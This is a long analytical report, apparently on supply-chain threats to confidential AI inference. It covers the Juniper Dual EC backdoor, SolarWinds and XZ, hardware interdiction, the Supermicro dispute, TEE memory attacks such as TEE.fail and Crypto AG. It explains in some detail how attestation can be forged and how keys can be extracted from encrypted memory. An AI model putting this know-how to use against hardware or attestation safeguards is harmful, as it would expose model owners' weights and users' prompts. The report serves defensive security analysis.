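Whoever chooses Q can arrange to know d. They pick a random number e, publish Q = eP, and keep d, the inverse of e modulo the number of points on the curve. This Q looks like any other point. Someone given only P and Q cannot find d without solving the problem that elliptic-curve cryptography relies on being hard. In the kleptography described above, Q is the attacker's public key and d is the private key.

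In September 2013 the New York Times reported on documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, which strongly implied that the NSA had deliberately built in this weakness. NIST withdrew its recommendation of Dual EC. Juniper responded that ScreenOS was safe because it used its own Q and passed Dual EC's output through a second generator, X9.31. The first precaution works only if nobody knows the d for Juniper's Q. The second would have stopped even an attacker who knew d, but X9.31 never ran.

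### What changed in ScreenOS in 2008

ScreenOS 6.2, released in October 2008, was the first version with Dual EC. Its random number routine was supposed to use Dual EC to seed X9.31, then fill a 32-byte buffer with X9.31's output, eight bytes at a time. A counter started at 0, and the loop that filled the buffer stopped once the counter passed 31.

The seeding step temporarily stored Dual EC's output in the same buffer and set the counter to 32 when it finished. In ScreenOS 6.1, the counter belonged only to the main routine. In 6.2, both routines shared it, so the counter was already at 32 when the loop started, and the loop never ran. The buffer still held raw Dual EC output, which the rest of ScreenOS then used as random numbers. Version 6.2 also reseeded on every call, instead of every 10,000 calls as 6.1 had, so in the default configuration this happened every time.

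An attacker also needed to see that raw output, which the VPN handshake exposed. To agree on keys, each side sends a nonce (a random number used once), usually unencrypted, and a public value computed from a private random number. ScreenOS took the nonce and the private number from the same generator. An attacker who recovered the generator's state from the nonce could therefore calculate the private number and, in most configurations, the keys for the whole connection.

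ScreenOS 6.1 sent 20-byte nonces, which would have left 12 bytes of r₁ hidden and about 2^96 candidates. Version 6.2 lengthened the nonces to 32 bytes, so each one contained exactly one output of the generator, including the two bytes used to check guesses.

The order of generation matters too, because the attacker can calculate later outputs but not earlier ones. ScreenOS 6.2 introduced a queue of nonces prepared in advance and filled it before the queue of private numbers. A connection's nonce could therefore be generated before its private number, even though ScreenOS sent the nonce after the public value. In a simple configuration, outputs 1 to 4 became nonces and outputs 5 and 6 became private numbers, so the first connection used output 1 as its nonce and output 5 as its private number. With that order, an attacker could decrypt a connection after recording only that connection.

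An HSM with the same generator might not leak its internal state as easily. The 12 to 16 random bytes sent with a typical ciphertext leave at least 2^128 candidates for that state, unless several such values come from one block of output. But many HSMs also return random bytes on request, and 32 raw bytes would be as useful to the attacker as a ScreenOS nonce.

### The swapped constant

In 2012 someone replaced Juniper's Q with another point. The new value first appeared in ScreenOS 6.3.0r12 in August and in 6.2.0r15 in September. The attacker also changed the expected result of a self-test that ran the generator on a fixed input. Without that change, the test would have failed. The attacker seems to have changed nothing else in the generator.

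Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) describes how hackers altered Juniper's ScreenOS code, based on two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. The hackers first stole a file of ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer. Juniper noticed the theft, but not that the hackers returned a short time later, reached a server where Juniper prepared new versions for release, and changed the code there. Checkoway and colleagues, who had only the finished firmware to work from, write that the attacker could change Juniper's source code repository. The two accounts differ slightly on where the code was changed, but in both, Juniper released the altered code as its own.

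Replacing Q would have been useless if X9.31 had processed the output, so the attacker must have worked out, or been told, that it didn't. The stolen source code probably helped the attacker discover this.

Someone also added a master password that gave administrator access to anyone who knew a valid username. SecurityWeek's *Juniper Firewall Backdoor Password Found in 6 Hours* explains that the password resembled the many debugging messages in the code, so a reader would probably skip over it. Checkoway and colleagues say the password was added before an April 2013 release, the security researcher HD Moore estimated late 2013, and Bloomberg gives 2014.

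The password was much cruder than the constant. Anyone who found it could use it, and a search engine for internet-connected devices listed about 26,000 NetScreen machines that accepted remote logins. Each login also left a record, although an intruder could delete it. Decrypting VPN traffic with d left no record on the device, because the attacker only had to copy data passing over the network.

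### Discovery and a test on a real device

Juniper announced on 17 December 2015 that an internal code review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS. It released patches but said little about how the code worked, so outsiders compared the patched firmware with the old. The security firm Fox-IT found the password in six hours.

Identifying the constant took more work, which the Google engineer Adam Langley recorded at the time in ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015). A long number differed between the two versions, and the numbers just before it were the published parameters of a standard elliptic curve. Ralf-Philipp Weinmann found that the code treated the changed number as the first coordinate of a point, and a nearby error message mentioned an elliptic-curve random number generator. This evidence suggested that the generator was Dual EC. Willem Pinckaers then spotted the shared counter,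 which explained why X9.31 had not prevented the attack.

Only the attacker knew the d for the attacker's Q, so nobody else could test that Q directly. Checkoway and colleagues therefore bought a NetScreen device and made their own Q, whose d they knew. They put it into the firmware, updated the self-test and a simple checksum, and installed the result. The device accepted the firmware without a valid signature because no signing certificate was installed. They then set up three VPN configurations, recorded a connection to each, and decrypted each connection using only its own packets.

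One of the three used an older version of the handshake protocol that mixes a shared password into the keys. The researchers already knew the password, but a real attacker would have to guess it. The newer version does not mix in the password this way, so it was easier to attack. In one rarely discussed mode of the older version, the two sides encrypt their nonces, which prevents the attack.

A customer could not have detected the change of Q from ScreenOS's output, but might have found that Dual EC's raw output was reaching the network. Checkoway and colleagues discovered that the first and thirty-first bytes of a nonce were never zero, because of an unrelated bug in how ScreenOS converted numbers to bytes. In 500 properly random nonces, the chance of seeing no zero in either position is about 2%. A tester who knew of this quirk could have shown that Juniper's 2013 assurance about X9.31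 was wrong.

An accredited laboratory evaluated ScreenOS for US government certification, with X9.31 as its approved generator, and also failed to notice that X9.31 never ran. Juniper's first patch in 2015 merely restored its old Q, and the company committed to removing Dual EC only after the press covered the researchers' results.

### Were the 2008 changes mistakes?

The 2012 attacker needed to change little because Juniper's 2008 release already contained the other changes the attack required. As far as the researchers know, Juniper's own engineers made those earlier changes. Whether any of them meant to weaken ScreenOS is still unsettled.

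The timing is suspicious because a single release introduced Dual EC, constant reseeding, the shared counter and the longer nonces, all of which the attack needed. It also added the nonce queue that made the attack work on single connections. Some of these changes are hard to explain as engineering. Checkoway and colleagues measured Dual EC as about 125 times slower than X9.31. Certification would have been an obvious reason to adopt a federal standard, but Juniper never sought it for Dual EC. The researchers know of no cryptographic benefit in nonces longer than 20 bytes. They also found no apparent reason for sharing the counter, and call the resulting flaw "particularly perplexing".

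Still, most of the changes have plausible innocent explanations. A former senior US intelligence official and three Juniper employees told Bloomberg that the Defense Department had tied some future contracts to the use of Dual EC. They said Juniper added the algorithm to satisfy a large customer, although its engineers knew that some experts suspected a backdoor. Dual EC is very slow, which is a good reason to prepare nonces in advance, and a 32-byte nonce matches the 32 bytes that the new routine returned. The shared counter is an ordinary programming error and hard to see. Several experienced researchers who expected to find a bug in that routine missed it until Pinckaers pointed it out. ScreenOS also has an undocumented command described as "Reduce PRNG to single stage", which suggests that whoever wrote it believed two generators normally ran.

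A plot would also have needed the d for Juniper's own Q, because any d the NSA may have known for the Q in the federal standard would not have worked on ScreenOS. So the evidence supports a deliberate decision to include Dual EC under pressure from a customer, but it doesn't show that anyone disabled the second generator on purpose.

Knowing how Juniper chose its Q would do much to settle the matter. Some procedures for generating the point let others verify that nobody is likely to know d. If Juniper used one, the 2008 changes gave nobody access until the attacker swapped the constant in 2012. But if somebody kept d, that person could have decrypted VPN traffic from 2008 onwards. Juniper has not explained how it generated the point, and nobody can tell from the finished firmware, because a Q whose d is known looks the same as one whose d is not. Juniper's version-control records, bug reports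 and internal emails might show how it was generated.

It is also unclear who made the changes and whom they harmed. Bloomberg reports that Juniper's investigation blamed both changes on APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. In response, China's foreign ministry objected to accusations made without conclusive evidence. No victim other than Juniper has come forward, and Juniper said customers had no way to tell whether anyone had decrypted their traffic. In 2018, the NSA told Senator Ron Wyden's staff that it had a "lessons learned" report on the affair, but later said it could not find the report.

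### Attacks that entered elsewhere

| Case | Point of entry | Time in customers' hands | Discovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Juniper's constant | Repository or release-preparation server | August 2012 to December 2015 | Juniper's own code review |
| SolarWinds | Build server | March to December 2020 | The security firm FireEye, while investigating a break-in at its own network |
| XZ Utils | Trusted maintainer, with altered release files | 24 February to 29 March 2024 | An engineer looking into slow logins |
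| PHP | Repository server | None; attackers added the code on 28 March 2021 | Developers checking new commits within hours |

When SolarWinds compiled its network-management software, Orion, malware on the build server replaced one source file with a copy containing a backdoor, then restored the original. Reviewing the repository would not have revealed the change. SolarWinds signed the resulting updates and sent them to customers. The attackers, whom Bloomberg identifies as Russian, got into nine US agencies and at least 100 companies, through this backdoor and by other methods.

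XZ Utils is a set of open-source compression tools that thousands of other projects include. A developer using the name Jia Tan began contributing in 2021 and gradually became one of its maintainers, with authority to publish releases. Jia Tan hid malicious code in the public repository, disguised as test data, but put the script that activated it only in the release files, which most Linux distributions used instead of the repository. On some systems, the code weakened OpenSSH, the standard program for remote logins, and let the attacker in without authorisation. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it because he happened to notice that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. Comparing the release files with the repository would have exposed the activating script.

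In the attack on PHP, a programming language that many websites use, the malicious commits carried the names of two well-known PHP developers. The commits would have let anyone run code on a web server by sending it a specially written request. Kokkonis and colleagues note that the change never reached an official release.

The attack on PHP was in code that many developers routinely read, and it lasted hours. Few people outside Juniper could read ScreenOS's source, and nobody routinely compared SolarWinds' compiled updates with their source. Most HSM firmware and many hypervisors are closed in the same way. However, four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the table includes only discovered attacks, so it may omit some that stayed hidden longer than Juniper's.

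### Stolen source code and signing keys

Many intrusions at vendors appear to end with theft. F5, which makes equipment for managing and securing network traffic, discovered an intrusion on 9 August 2025 and announced it on 15 October, after the US Department of Justice allowed a delay. CyberScoop's *F5 discloses breach tied to nation-state threat actor* reports that the attackers had long-term access to the development environment of BIG-IP, F5's main product line. They stole parts of its source code and details of vulnerabilities that F5 was still fixing. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that investigators linked the intrusion to UNC5221, an espionage group based in China.

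F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) states that the company found no evidence of changes to its source code or its build and release systems, and that two security firms, NCC Group and IOActive, confirmed this. NCC Group also said its review had so far found no malicious code or backdoors in the source. Because F5's reviewers were outsiders looking for planted code, this is better evidence than Juniper had in 2012, when its investigators concluded that the hackers had come only for trade secrets. But a review could miss a flaw as small as one constant, so it would be most convincing if it compared the current code with copies made before the break-in.

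Stolen source code is useful to attackers even if they don't alter it. In *Confirmed compromise of F5 network*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that the attackers could study the code for accidental flaws and write exploits for them. They could also use the code to plan a later alteration, as Juniper's attackers apparently did.

In the spring of 2026, attackers similarly breached Cisco, which makes network equipment and its firmware. They had first compromised Trivy, a software vulnerability scanner that Cisco's developers had obtained from another supplier, and stolen credentials through it. According to a BleepingComputer report relayed by the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), they used these credentials to enter Cisco's build systems and developers' workstations and copied more than 300 private repositories. SC Media's *Trivy supply chain intrusion reportedly compromises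 Cisco source code* adds that they took data from dozens of devices.

The Hacker News' *BO Team Exploits Log4Shell in VMware vCenter, Compromises Russian Firm's Code-Signing Server* (November 2026) described how a hacking group called BO Team reached a Russian software developer's build and code-signing servers. The group got in through vCenter, the program administrators use to manage VMware's hypervisors, by exploiting a vulnerability that had been public since 2021. Nobody has confirmed that the group released malicious software. An intruder who controls a signing server can often have it sign a malicious file without copying the key.

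Other attackers have obtained the keys themselves. Binarly (2025), a firmware security company, lists two large leaks that included keys for Boot Guard, an Intel feature that checks the first firmware a computer runs at startup. A 2022 leak exposed five such keys and affected 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. In April 2023 a ransomware group stole 1.5 terabytes of data from the computer maker MSI, including four Boot Guard keys that affected 116 devices and 27 keys for signing firmware images. Manufacturers permanently burn a fingerprint of the Boot Guard key into each machine, so they can't replace a leaked key on machines already sold. An attacker with the key still has to install forged firmware on the target, for example with administrator access or by handling the machine before it is delivered.

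A vendor's carelessness can give an attacker the same power. AMI supplies the basic firmware that many manufacturers adapt for their computers, and it gave them sample keys for testing. *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (Schneier, 2024) quotes an article reporting that these keys ended up in products from HP, Lenovo, Fujitsu, Supermicro and others, where they helped control which software could run at start-up. One of the keys had leaked publicly, and the leak went largely unnoticed until January 2023, when Binarly's researchers found it while investigating a different supply-chain incident.

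## How could hardware be altered on its way to a data centre?

An attacker who can't get into a vendor's build system may still be able to alter its machines, because a server changes hands many times before it reaches a data centre. River Loop Security (2018), a hardware security firm, traced one such route using public disclosures by Supermicro, a US maker of servers and server boards. Supermicro does most of its design work itself. Ablecom, a Taiwanese company, coordinates the contract manufacturers that make the parts, then stores the parts and ships them to Supermicro's sites in California, the Netherlands or Taiwan for final assembly. In 2016 Supermicro reported about 800 customers, mainly distributors, so a server often passed through another company before reaching the one that ran it.

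### Who handles a server

| Stage | Who has access | What they could change | Customers reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip factory, including testing | Chip designers, factory and test engineers | Circuits, built-in keys and settings, test results | Every buyer of the chip, or one batch |
| Board assembly | Contract manufacturers and their parts suppliers | The board's wiring, an added or swapped part, firmware | Every buyer of the board if its design changes, otherwise one batch |
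| Integrator (the company that assembles the finished server) | Assembly technicians, staff who install firmware | Memory modules, plug-in cards, firmware, settings | One order, or all of the integrator's customers if its standard firmware image changes |
| Carrier, customs and warehouse | Drivers, warehouse staff, customs officers, government agents | Firmware, an added or swapped part, the whole unit | Usually one shipment |
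| Loading dock | Receiving staff, contractors, installers | The same as in transit | One site |

A change made early in the supply chain reaches more customers, but more people then have a chance to find it. Someone in a chip factory also may not know which chips will end up in an AI company's servers, while someone who intercepts a shipment can read the address on the label.

*Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits* (Areno, 2020), an Intel white paper, matches known attacks to the stages of a chip's life. A malicious chip can meet every design requirement until it receives a trigger that testers are unlikely to produce, and a dishonest tester can falsify the results. After testing, staff load each chip with its keys and set its electrical fuses, which control access to sensitive functions. An insider at this point could give selected chips weak keys or leave a restricted function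 available. The chips' circuits would still match the approved design, so taking the chips apart to compare them with it would not reveal the attack.

A changed part may not attract attention at board assembly, because manufacturers often substitute parts when supplies run short or prices rise. An attacker can also mix malicious parts into a supplier's stock, so that they arrive alongside sound ones. Areno notes that a malicious part is easy to slip in at stages where people check parts only by eye, though it may differ measurably in power use or speed once it is running.

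The integrator is the first company on this route that may know both the complete machine and its buyer. Its technicians fit the processors, accelerators, memory modules and any HSM cards, and can swap a module without soldering. An attacker who intercepts the server in transit has the advantage that the most extensive tests are already over. Replacing firmware is often the simplest alteration, and Areno warns that many components don't check their firmware before running it.

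### Interdiction by the NSA

Interdiction means intercepting a shipment, altering the goods and sending them on. The NSA described the practice in its own documents. *IRONCHEF* (Schneier, 2014) reproduces an entry from a leaked catalogue of implants, which are hidden components and programs that the agency's hacking division could place in a target's equipment. The entry, from about 2008, names the HP ProLiant 380DL G5 server.

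IRONCHEF combined a software implant with a hardware implant that could send and receive by radio. If the server's owner removed the software, agents could use the hardware to get back in, find out why the software had gone, and reinstall it. Wiping the disks would therefore not have kept the attacker out. The entry says that the NSA installed both implants "through interdiction" and lists them as ready for immediate delivery. It doesn't say how many servers the agency altered or who owned them.

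The journalist Glenn Greenwald published further evidence in his book *No Place to Hide* in May 2014. A 2010 NSA document described how the agency diverted shipments of servers, routers and other network devices to a secret location, where staff installed implants, repacked the devices and sent them on. A photograph showed people opening a box with a Cisco logo, and Cisco's chief executive protested to President Obama.

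These documents are strong evidence because the agency wrote them for its own use. They describe operations against chosen targets, which fits the limited reach of an attack in transit. They show that a state can open and reseal a shipment, but they are more than a decade old and predate the TEEs that cloud servers now use, so they don't show that its implants could read a TEE's memory.

### AI servers opened and repacked in transit

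More recently, Reuters reported in *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025) that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips, citing two people with direct knowledge. The authorities chose shipments that they were investigating and thought likely to reach China in breach of export controls. Five other people in the supply chain said they knew of trackers, usually hidden in the packaging, in shipments of Dell and Supermicro AI servers.

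In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers with NVIDIA chips had large trackers on the boxes, smaller ones inside the packaging, and some inside the servers. Reuters could not establish how often this happens, and its supply-chain sources did not know who installed the trackers or where along the route. One source said that agents only sometimes tell an uninvolved company about a tracker. Dell said it was not aware of any government programme to place trackers in its shipments, and Supermicro declined to comment on any tracking by the authorities.

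Location trackers report where a shipment is, and nothing in the news coverage suggests that these ones could read a server's memory or affect its operation. But whoever put them inside the servers had to open the machines and could have fitted something else. Smugglers also open the machines. Two resellers in China told Reuters that they regularly inspected diverted servers for trackers.

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men, including a co-founder of Supermicro, with diverting AI servers to China. According to the indictment, as quoted by CFO Dive, the defendants worked with a company in Southeast Asia that had a logistics firm repack the servers in unmarked boxes. The scheme allegedly involved servers worth about $2.5 billion.

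To hide the missing machines, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. Fortune (2026) describes surveillance footage that, according to prosecutors, shows one defendant and another man loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them to the replicas. Prosecutors say the replicas then fooled US Department of Commerce auditors. A broker has since pleaded guilty, while the co-founder denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

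The alleged aim was to evade export controls, and prosecutors don't accuse anyone of planting implants. Still, if the account of the audit is right, serial numbers and intact packaging are poor evidence that a box contains the machine that left the factory, so a buyer has to examine the hardware itself on arrival.

### The dispute over Supermicro's boards

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had added chips the size of a grain of rice to Supermicro motherboards during manufacture, and that the boards had reached US companies including Apple and Amazon. Further articles alleged that someone had hidden implants in network connectors and tampered with firmware updates for network cards in 2015. If the main story had been right, the attack would have happened during board assembly and could have had far more victims than the NSA's interceptions.

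Apple, Amazon, Supermicro and the Chinese government all denied Bloomberg's report of hardware tampering. The US Department of Homeland Security and the British intelligence agency GCHQ supported the companies, and Dan Coats, then the US Director of National Intelligence, said he had "seen no evidence" of such tampering. Joe Fitzpatrick, one of only two named sources in the article, doubted the story and thought Bloomberg had taken his quotes out of context. Supermicro's shares lost nearly half their value on the day of the report.

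Engineers mostly accepted that such an implant could work. In *Much Ado About Hardware Implants*, Wood (2018) of NCC Group asked how an attacker might make one work. Wood considered the management controller the best target because it can reach the server's memory, disks and network connection, and through them the hypervisor.

An attacker could add a small component that alters a controller's firmware on its way from the storage chip to the controller. The stored copy would remain correct, so an auditor who compared it with a good copy would miss the attack, though they would notice a change to the stored firmware itself. A controller that checked the firmware's signature would usually reject the altered version. However, some devices read their firmware twice, first to check it and then to run it, and the added component can leave the first reading intact and alter the second. NCC Group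 has built tools that do this.

Such an implant is easier to spot if the attacker attaches it to a finished board, because it needs wires that a trained eye can see. An attacker who changes the board's design before manufacture can instead route the connections inside the board, and Wood thought that hardly anyone without the original design files would detect the change.

Wood had two reasons to doubt Bloomberg's account. The implant it described contacted its controllers over the internet, and security teams as good as Apple's and Amazon's should have spotted that traffic immediately, although an implant that stayed silent until triggered would be harder to catch. Wood also questioned the motive. Wood had investigated breaches at factories and knew of malware on test stations, used parts sold as new, and organised criminals bribing workers, but the people behind such schemes usually wanted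 money. Wood concluded that the attack was possible but that outsiders could not tell whether it had happened.

River Loop Security examined Supermicro motherboards to test the allegation. Its engineers took the machines apart, traced the connections between chips, X-rayed some boards for buried components, and compared the boards' firmware with published versions. They found no suspicious chips, but they were working without Supermicro's circuit diagrams. They also warned that even a perfect check of one board gives no assurance about the next ten thousand from the same production line.

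Supermicro told its customers in December 2018 that an outside investigations firm had also tested its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg published a longer article in February 2021 that quoted former officials by name, and Supermicro again rejected the story. None of the articles came with an altered board or a technical analysis that independent engineers could check, so the allegation remains unverified. The lack of a board is stronger evidence against a mass implant than against a handful of altered machines sent to chosen customers, because many owners of Supermicro servers had reason to look for a mass implant after 2018.

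### Getting past an HSM's tamper response

An implant in a server used for confidential inference would still face defences that most of the servers in these cases lacked. One is an HSM's tamper response, which erases the device's keys when sensors detect that someone has opened or drilled into its casing.

Tamper sensors protect keys already in an HSM by erasing them when someone opens the device. A new HSM doesn't yet hold the model owner's keys, because the owner generates them after installation. Someone who opened it in transit couldn't steal those keys, but could try to add a component to capture them later. If the sensors run on a battery during shipping, opening the device may erase the identity key that the manufacturer installed, and the buyer could notice that the HSM can no longer prove its origin.

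An attacker in the factory can avoid this problem by adding the component before anyone seals the case and activates the sensors. The tamper response then helps the attacker, because it discourages the owner from opening the device to inspect it. Someone who replaces the whole unit with a counterfeit also avoids the sensors, but has to copy the manufacturer's identity key or hope that the buyer doesn't check it.

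An implant could also sit outside the sealed case, in the server the HSM is connected to. It couldn't read the master key, but if the HSM returns decrypted data keys for the KMS software to re-encrypt for the TEE, the implant might copy one from the server's memory. If the HSM decrypts and re-encrypts the data key itself, the key never leaves the case in readable form, but an implant that took over the KMS software could still send the HSM decryption requests.

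### What encrypted memory reveals

On an ordinary server, an implant on the connection between processor and memory can read everything that passes. A TEE's data crosses the same connection as ciphertext, but the encryption in current server TEEs is deterministic. The ciphertext depends on the key K, the physical address a and the data m:

C = E(K, a, m)

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears twice. Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers avoided this by changing an additional encryption input at every write, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel gave up that protection on servers to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Server TEEs also lost protection against an attacker on the memory connection who restores an old ciphertext.

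Researchers have published several attacks that exploit these properties. Three of them, BadRAM, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, affect the processors that confidential inference relies on.

| Attack | What the researchers broke | Cost of equipment | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadRAM (December 2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | Under $10, according to SecurityWeek | The memory module, plus control of the host's software |
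| Battering RAM (September 2025) | AMD SEV-SNP and Intel SGX, an older TEE that protects single programs | Under €50, according to KU Leuven | The motherboard, plus control of the host's software |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | AMD SEV-SNP, Intel SGX and Intel TDX | Under $1,000, according to Chuang and colleagues | A memory slot, plus control of the operating system's core |

Every memory module contains a small chip that gives the processor the module's size and speed at start-up. In the BadRAM attack, researchers from KU Leuven, the University of Lübeck and the University of Birmingham altered this information so that a module appeared twice its real size. Two different addresses then led to the same place in memory. SEV-SNP's table of page ownership stops the hypervisor from writing to a protected page at its proper address, but the hypervisor could use the second address to overwrite the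 page or restore an older encrypted copy. It could also tamper with the ownership table.

AMD rated the problem as medium severity, 5.3 out of 10, in *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* (2024). Some memory modules don't lock the chip that reports their size, and on those an attacker with full control of the host's software could change the reported size without touching the machine. AMD recommended using modules that lock the chip. It also released firmware that checks for duplicate addresses at start-up and records in the attestation report that the check found none.

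**Battering RAM.** The next attack got around that check with a small circuit board, which researchers from KU Leuven and Birmingham placed between the processor and the memory. The board passed signals through unchanged during startup, then redirected addresses once the check was over. On Intel machines, this let the researchers read and write memory protected by SGX. KU Leuven says an attacker can do this without leaving a trace. It says attackers could get at the motherboard through maintenance staff or the kind of government surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed.

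AMD declined to release a fix, writing in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that the attack falls outside SEV-SNP's published threat model. Intel (2025) took the same position and did not assign the problem an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It added that some newer Xeon processors have an optional integrity mode that adds protection against redirected addresses.

In TEE.fail, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that an attacker can extract secrets by observing encrypted data on its way to and from DDR5 memory, the type in current servers, without changing anything in memory. They built their equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

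Their main target was the secret key d with which an Intel processor vouches for its attestation reports. To sign a message with the hash h, the processor picks a secret one-time number k and publishes two numbers, r and s. The four are related by

d = r⁻¹(sk − h) mod n

where n is a public constant, so anyone who learns k can calculate d. The signing program works through k a few bits at a time, and for each group of bits it fetches one entry from a table in memory. If it takes four bits at a time, the table has 16 entries. The researchers recorded the ciphertext of each entry as the program filled the table, then recognised the same ciphertexts when the program fetched them again. Each match revealed the next few bits of k. They needed to observe only one signature to get the key, on a machine whose software was fully up to date.

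With this key, Chuang and colleagues could sign false attestation reports. In one test they served a language model without any TEE protection, and the service still passed NVIDIA's attestation check because they presented a report from a GPU in another computer. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors, which hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor. That feature doesn't stop a device on the memory connection from reading the ciphertext.

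Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail as they had to Battering RAM. Intel still considers such physical attacks out of scope (*TEE.fail*, 2025), and AMD said it plans no mitigation (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel told the researchers that an update can't change the part of the chip that encrypts memory, so a full fix would require new processors. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack.

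### Fitting the device before delivery

The vendors' replies leave physical security to whoever runs the data centre. *TEE Anchor* reasonably points out that machines in tightly guarded sites are harder to attack this way, because someone has to install the device. But an attacker who installs it at the integrator's plant or in a warehouse never has to pass the guards, because the provider's own staff carry the altered server inside and connect it.

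BadRAM would suit a parts supplier particularly well because it adds no component, so an altered module looks the same as a sound one. AMD's start-up check should catch it on updated machines. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM device can stay inactive until the attacker switches it on. Tests of the server's behaviour on arrival might therefore miss it, although someone who opened the case could see it. The device works only with DDR4, an older type of memory that the latest server processors don't use.

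TEE.fail would be harder to build into a server before delivery. The researchers recorded memory traffic with a logic analyser, a laboratory instrument, and could watch only one memory channel at a time. Intel requires at least eight memory modules, or 16 channels, for TDX to run, so the researchers changed the operating system's kernel to send the data they wanted through the channel they were watching. A hidden version would have to fit inside a closed server and either process its recordings there or send them out unnoticed. A well-funded state agency might manage this, but the published experiment doesn't demonstrate it.

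All three attacks also require control of the host's software, so an attacker who fitted a device in transit would still need an accomplice at the provider, a later break-in or a malicious hypervisor. SEV-SNP and TDX protect against such a hypervisor, but that protection mostly depends on the memory behaving normally. An attacker who tampered with both could obtain weights and prompts that neither change would expose alone.

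Since the disclosure of TEE.fail, some services have begun to verify that a processor is in a known cloud data centre, or to accept only processors on an approved list. Intel suggests that platform owners use certificates to show which machines they control. These measures exclude a doctored server in someone's home but not one altered before delivery, because that server's processor is genuine, on the approved list and in the right data centre.

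## Has a maker of cryptographic hardware or hypervisors shipped a planted flaw?

For decades, the Swiss company Crypto AG sold governments cipher machines with planted flaws that let American and German intelligence services break the encryption. From 1970, those services secretly owned the company. Evidence of planted flaws in the products used in confidential inference is much weaker.

A vendor that ships a planted flaw may not know about it. In 2012, Juniper unknowingly shipped a constant that an intruder had swapped, whereas Crypto AG's chief executives knew their products contained planted flaws. A vendor can also adopt a weakened standard in good faith. Raghib Hussain, a president of the chip maker Marvell, cites NIST's validation records as showing that about 80 products with chips from various vendors implemented Dual EC. A vendor that was broken into may find the flaw in its own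 code review, and one that followed a bad standard can drop it once experts object. But if the vendor is cooperating with the attacker, its reviews and patches can't be trusted.

### Crypto AG and its secret owners

The most detailed public account is Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, which draws on leaked CIA and German intelligence documents. The inventor Boris Hagelin opened Crypto AG in 1952 and had an informal understanding with American codebreakers from the start. Under a written agreement in 1960, the CIA paid Hagelin $600,000 plus $75,000 a year to restrict which countries could buy secure machines. The CIA and NSA later agreed to rewrite the manuals so that customers would get different instructions for using the machines securely.

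In June 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, bought Crypto AG in equal shares for 25 million Swiss francs. They hid their ownership behind a Liechtenstein law firm and bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds them. The BND agreed to leave in December 1993, partly for fear of exposure, and the CIA became sole owner on 30 June 1994. A Swedish entrepreneur took over much of the business in 2018, possibly without knowing of the CIA's role, and the old company was liquidated in 2019.

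By the time of the sale, the NSA was already designing ciphers for the company. Electronic cipher machines of the period used shift registers, rows of bits that move along one place at each step. The register outputs the bit at one end and fills the gap at the other with the sum, modulo 2, of bits from chosen positions. The sender combines this output with the message to encrypt it. For a register with n positions, the output bits s follow the rule

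s(t+n) = c₀s(t) + c₁s(t+1) + … + cₙ₋₁s(t+n−1) mod 2

where each c is 1 if that position is included in the sum and 0 if it isn't.

With well-chosen positions, a 16-bit register runs for 65,535 bits before it repeats, and its output has almost equal numbers of ones and zeros. But an eavesdropper who knows 32 consecutive output bits can solve 16 equations for the 16 unknown values of c and then calculate the rest of the output. Correctly guessing four eight-bit characters of a message would reveal those 32 bits.

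Real machines combined registers in more complicated ways. In the mid-1960s, Peter Jenks of the NSA found a design that looked random to outsiders but could be broken by the agency with expensive custom-built equipment. Jenks first applied the idea to an existing mechanical machine, the CX-52, which the company then advertised as more secure.

Most of the planted flaws weakened the cipher in this way. An exception was the CSE-280, a voice encryptor used by the Syrian army, which sent its key hidden in the signal that synchronised the two devices at the start of each transmission. An HSM that leaked its master key through an initialisation vector would work on the same principle.

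The company did not weaken every device. Switzerland and Sweden were supposed to get secure versions. So were NATO members at first, but the NSA gradually removed several allies from the list. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, concludes that Swiss authorities probably never received weak devices, and adds that they could check the devices and even influence their design. Finding no flaw in one customer's device was therefore weak evidence that other customers' devices were secure.

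Crypto Museum reports that by about 1980 the NSA could read 96% of the traffic it intercepted from electronic machines whose design it and the Germans had influenced. For new machines from Gretag, an independent Swiss competitor, the figure was about 7%. In 1988 the operation decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages, 80–90% of Iran's total traffic. The National Security Archive's *Operation Condor Countries Used Crypto AG Devices* (2020) adds that the South American military dictatorships in the Condor alliance used the machines without knowing that the CIA owned their maker.

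### Customers who found the flaws

Several customers discovered that their machines were weak, but discovery rarely ended the surveillance.

| Year | Machine | Who found a weakness | Crypto AG's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1976 | H-460 | Italy and Egypt | A new cipher for each customer, which the NSA could still break with more computing power |
| 1978 | T-450 | Egypt | An NSA replacement that was stronger but still breakable |
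| 1978 | MCC-314 | Yugoslavia | The company's own engineers supplied a fix before the NSA could offer one |
| 1979 | HC-500 series | A Crypto AG engineer, then the Argentine navy | Replacement chips with a revised NSA cipher |

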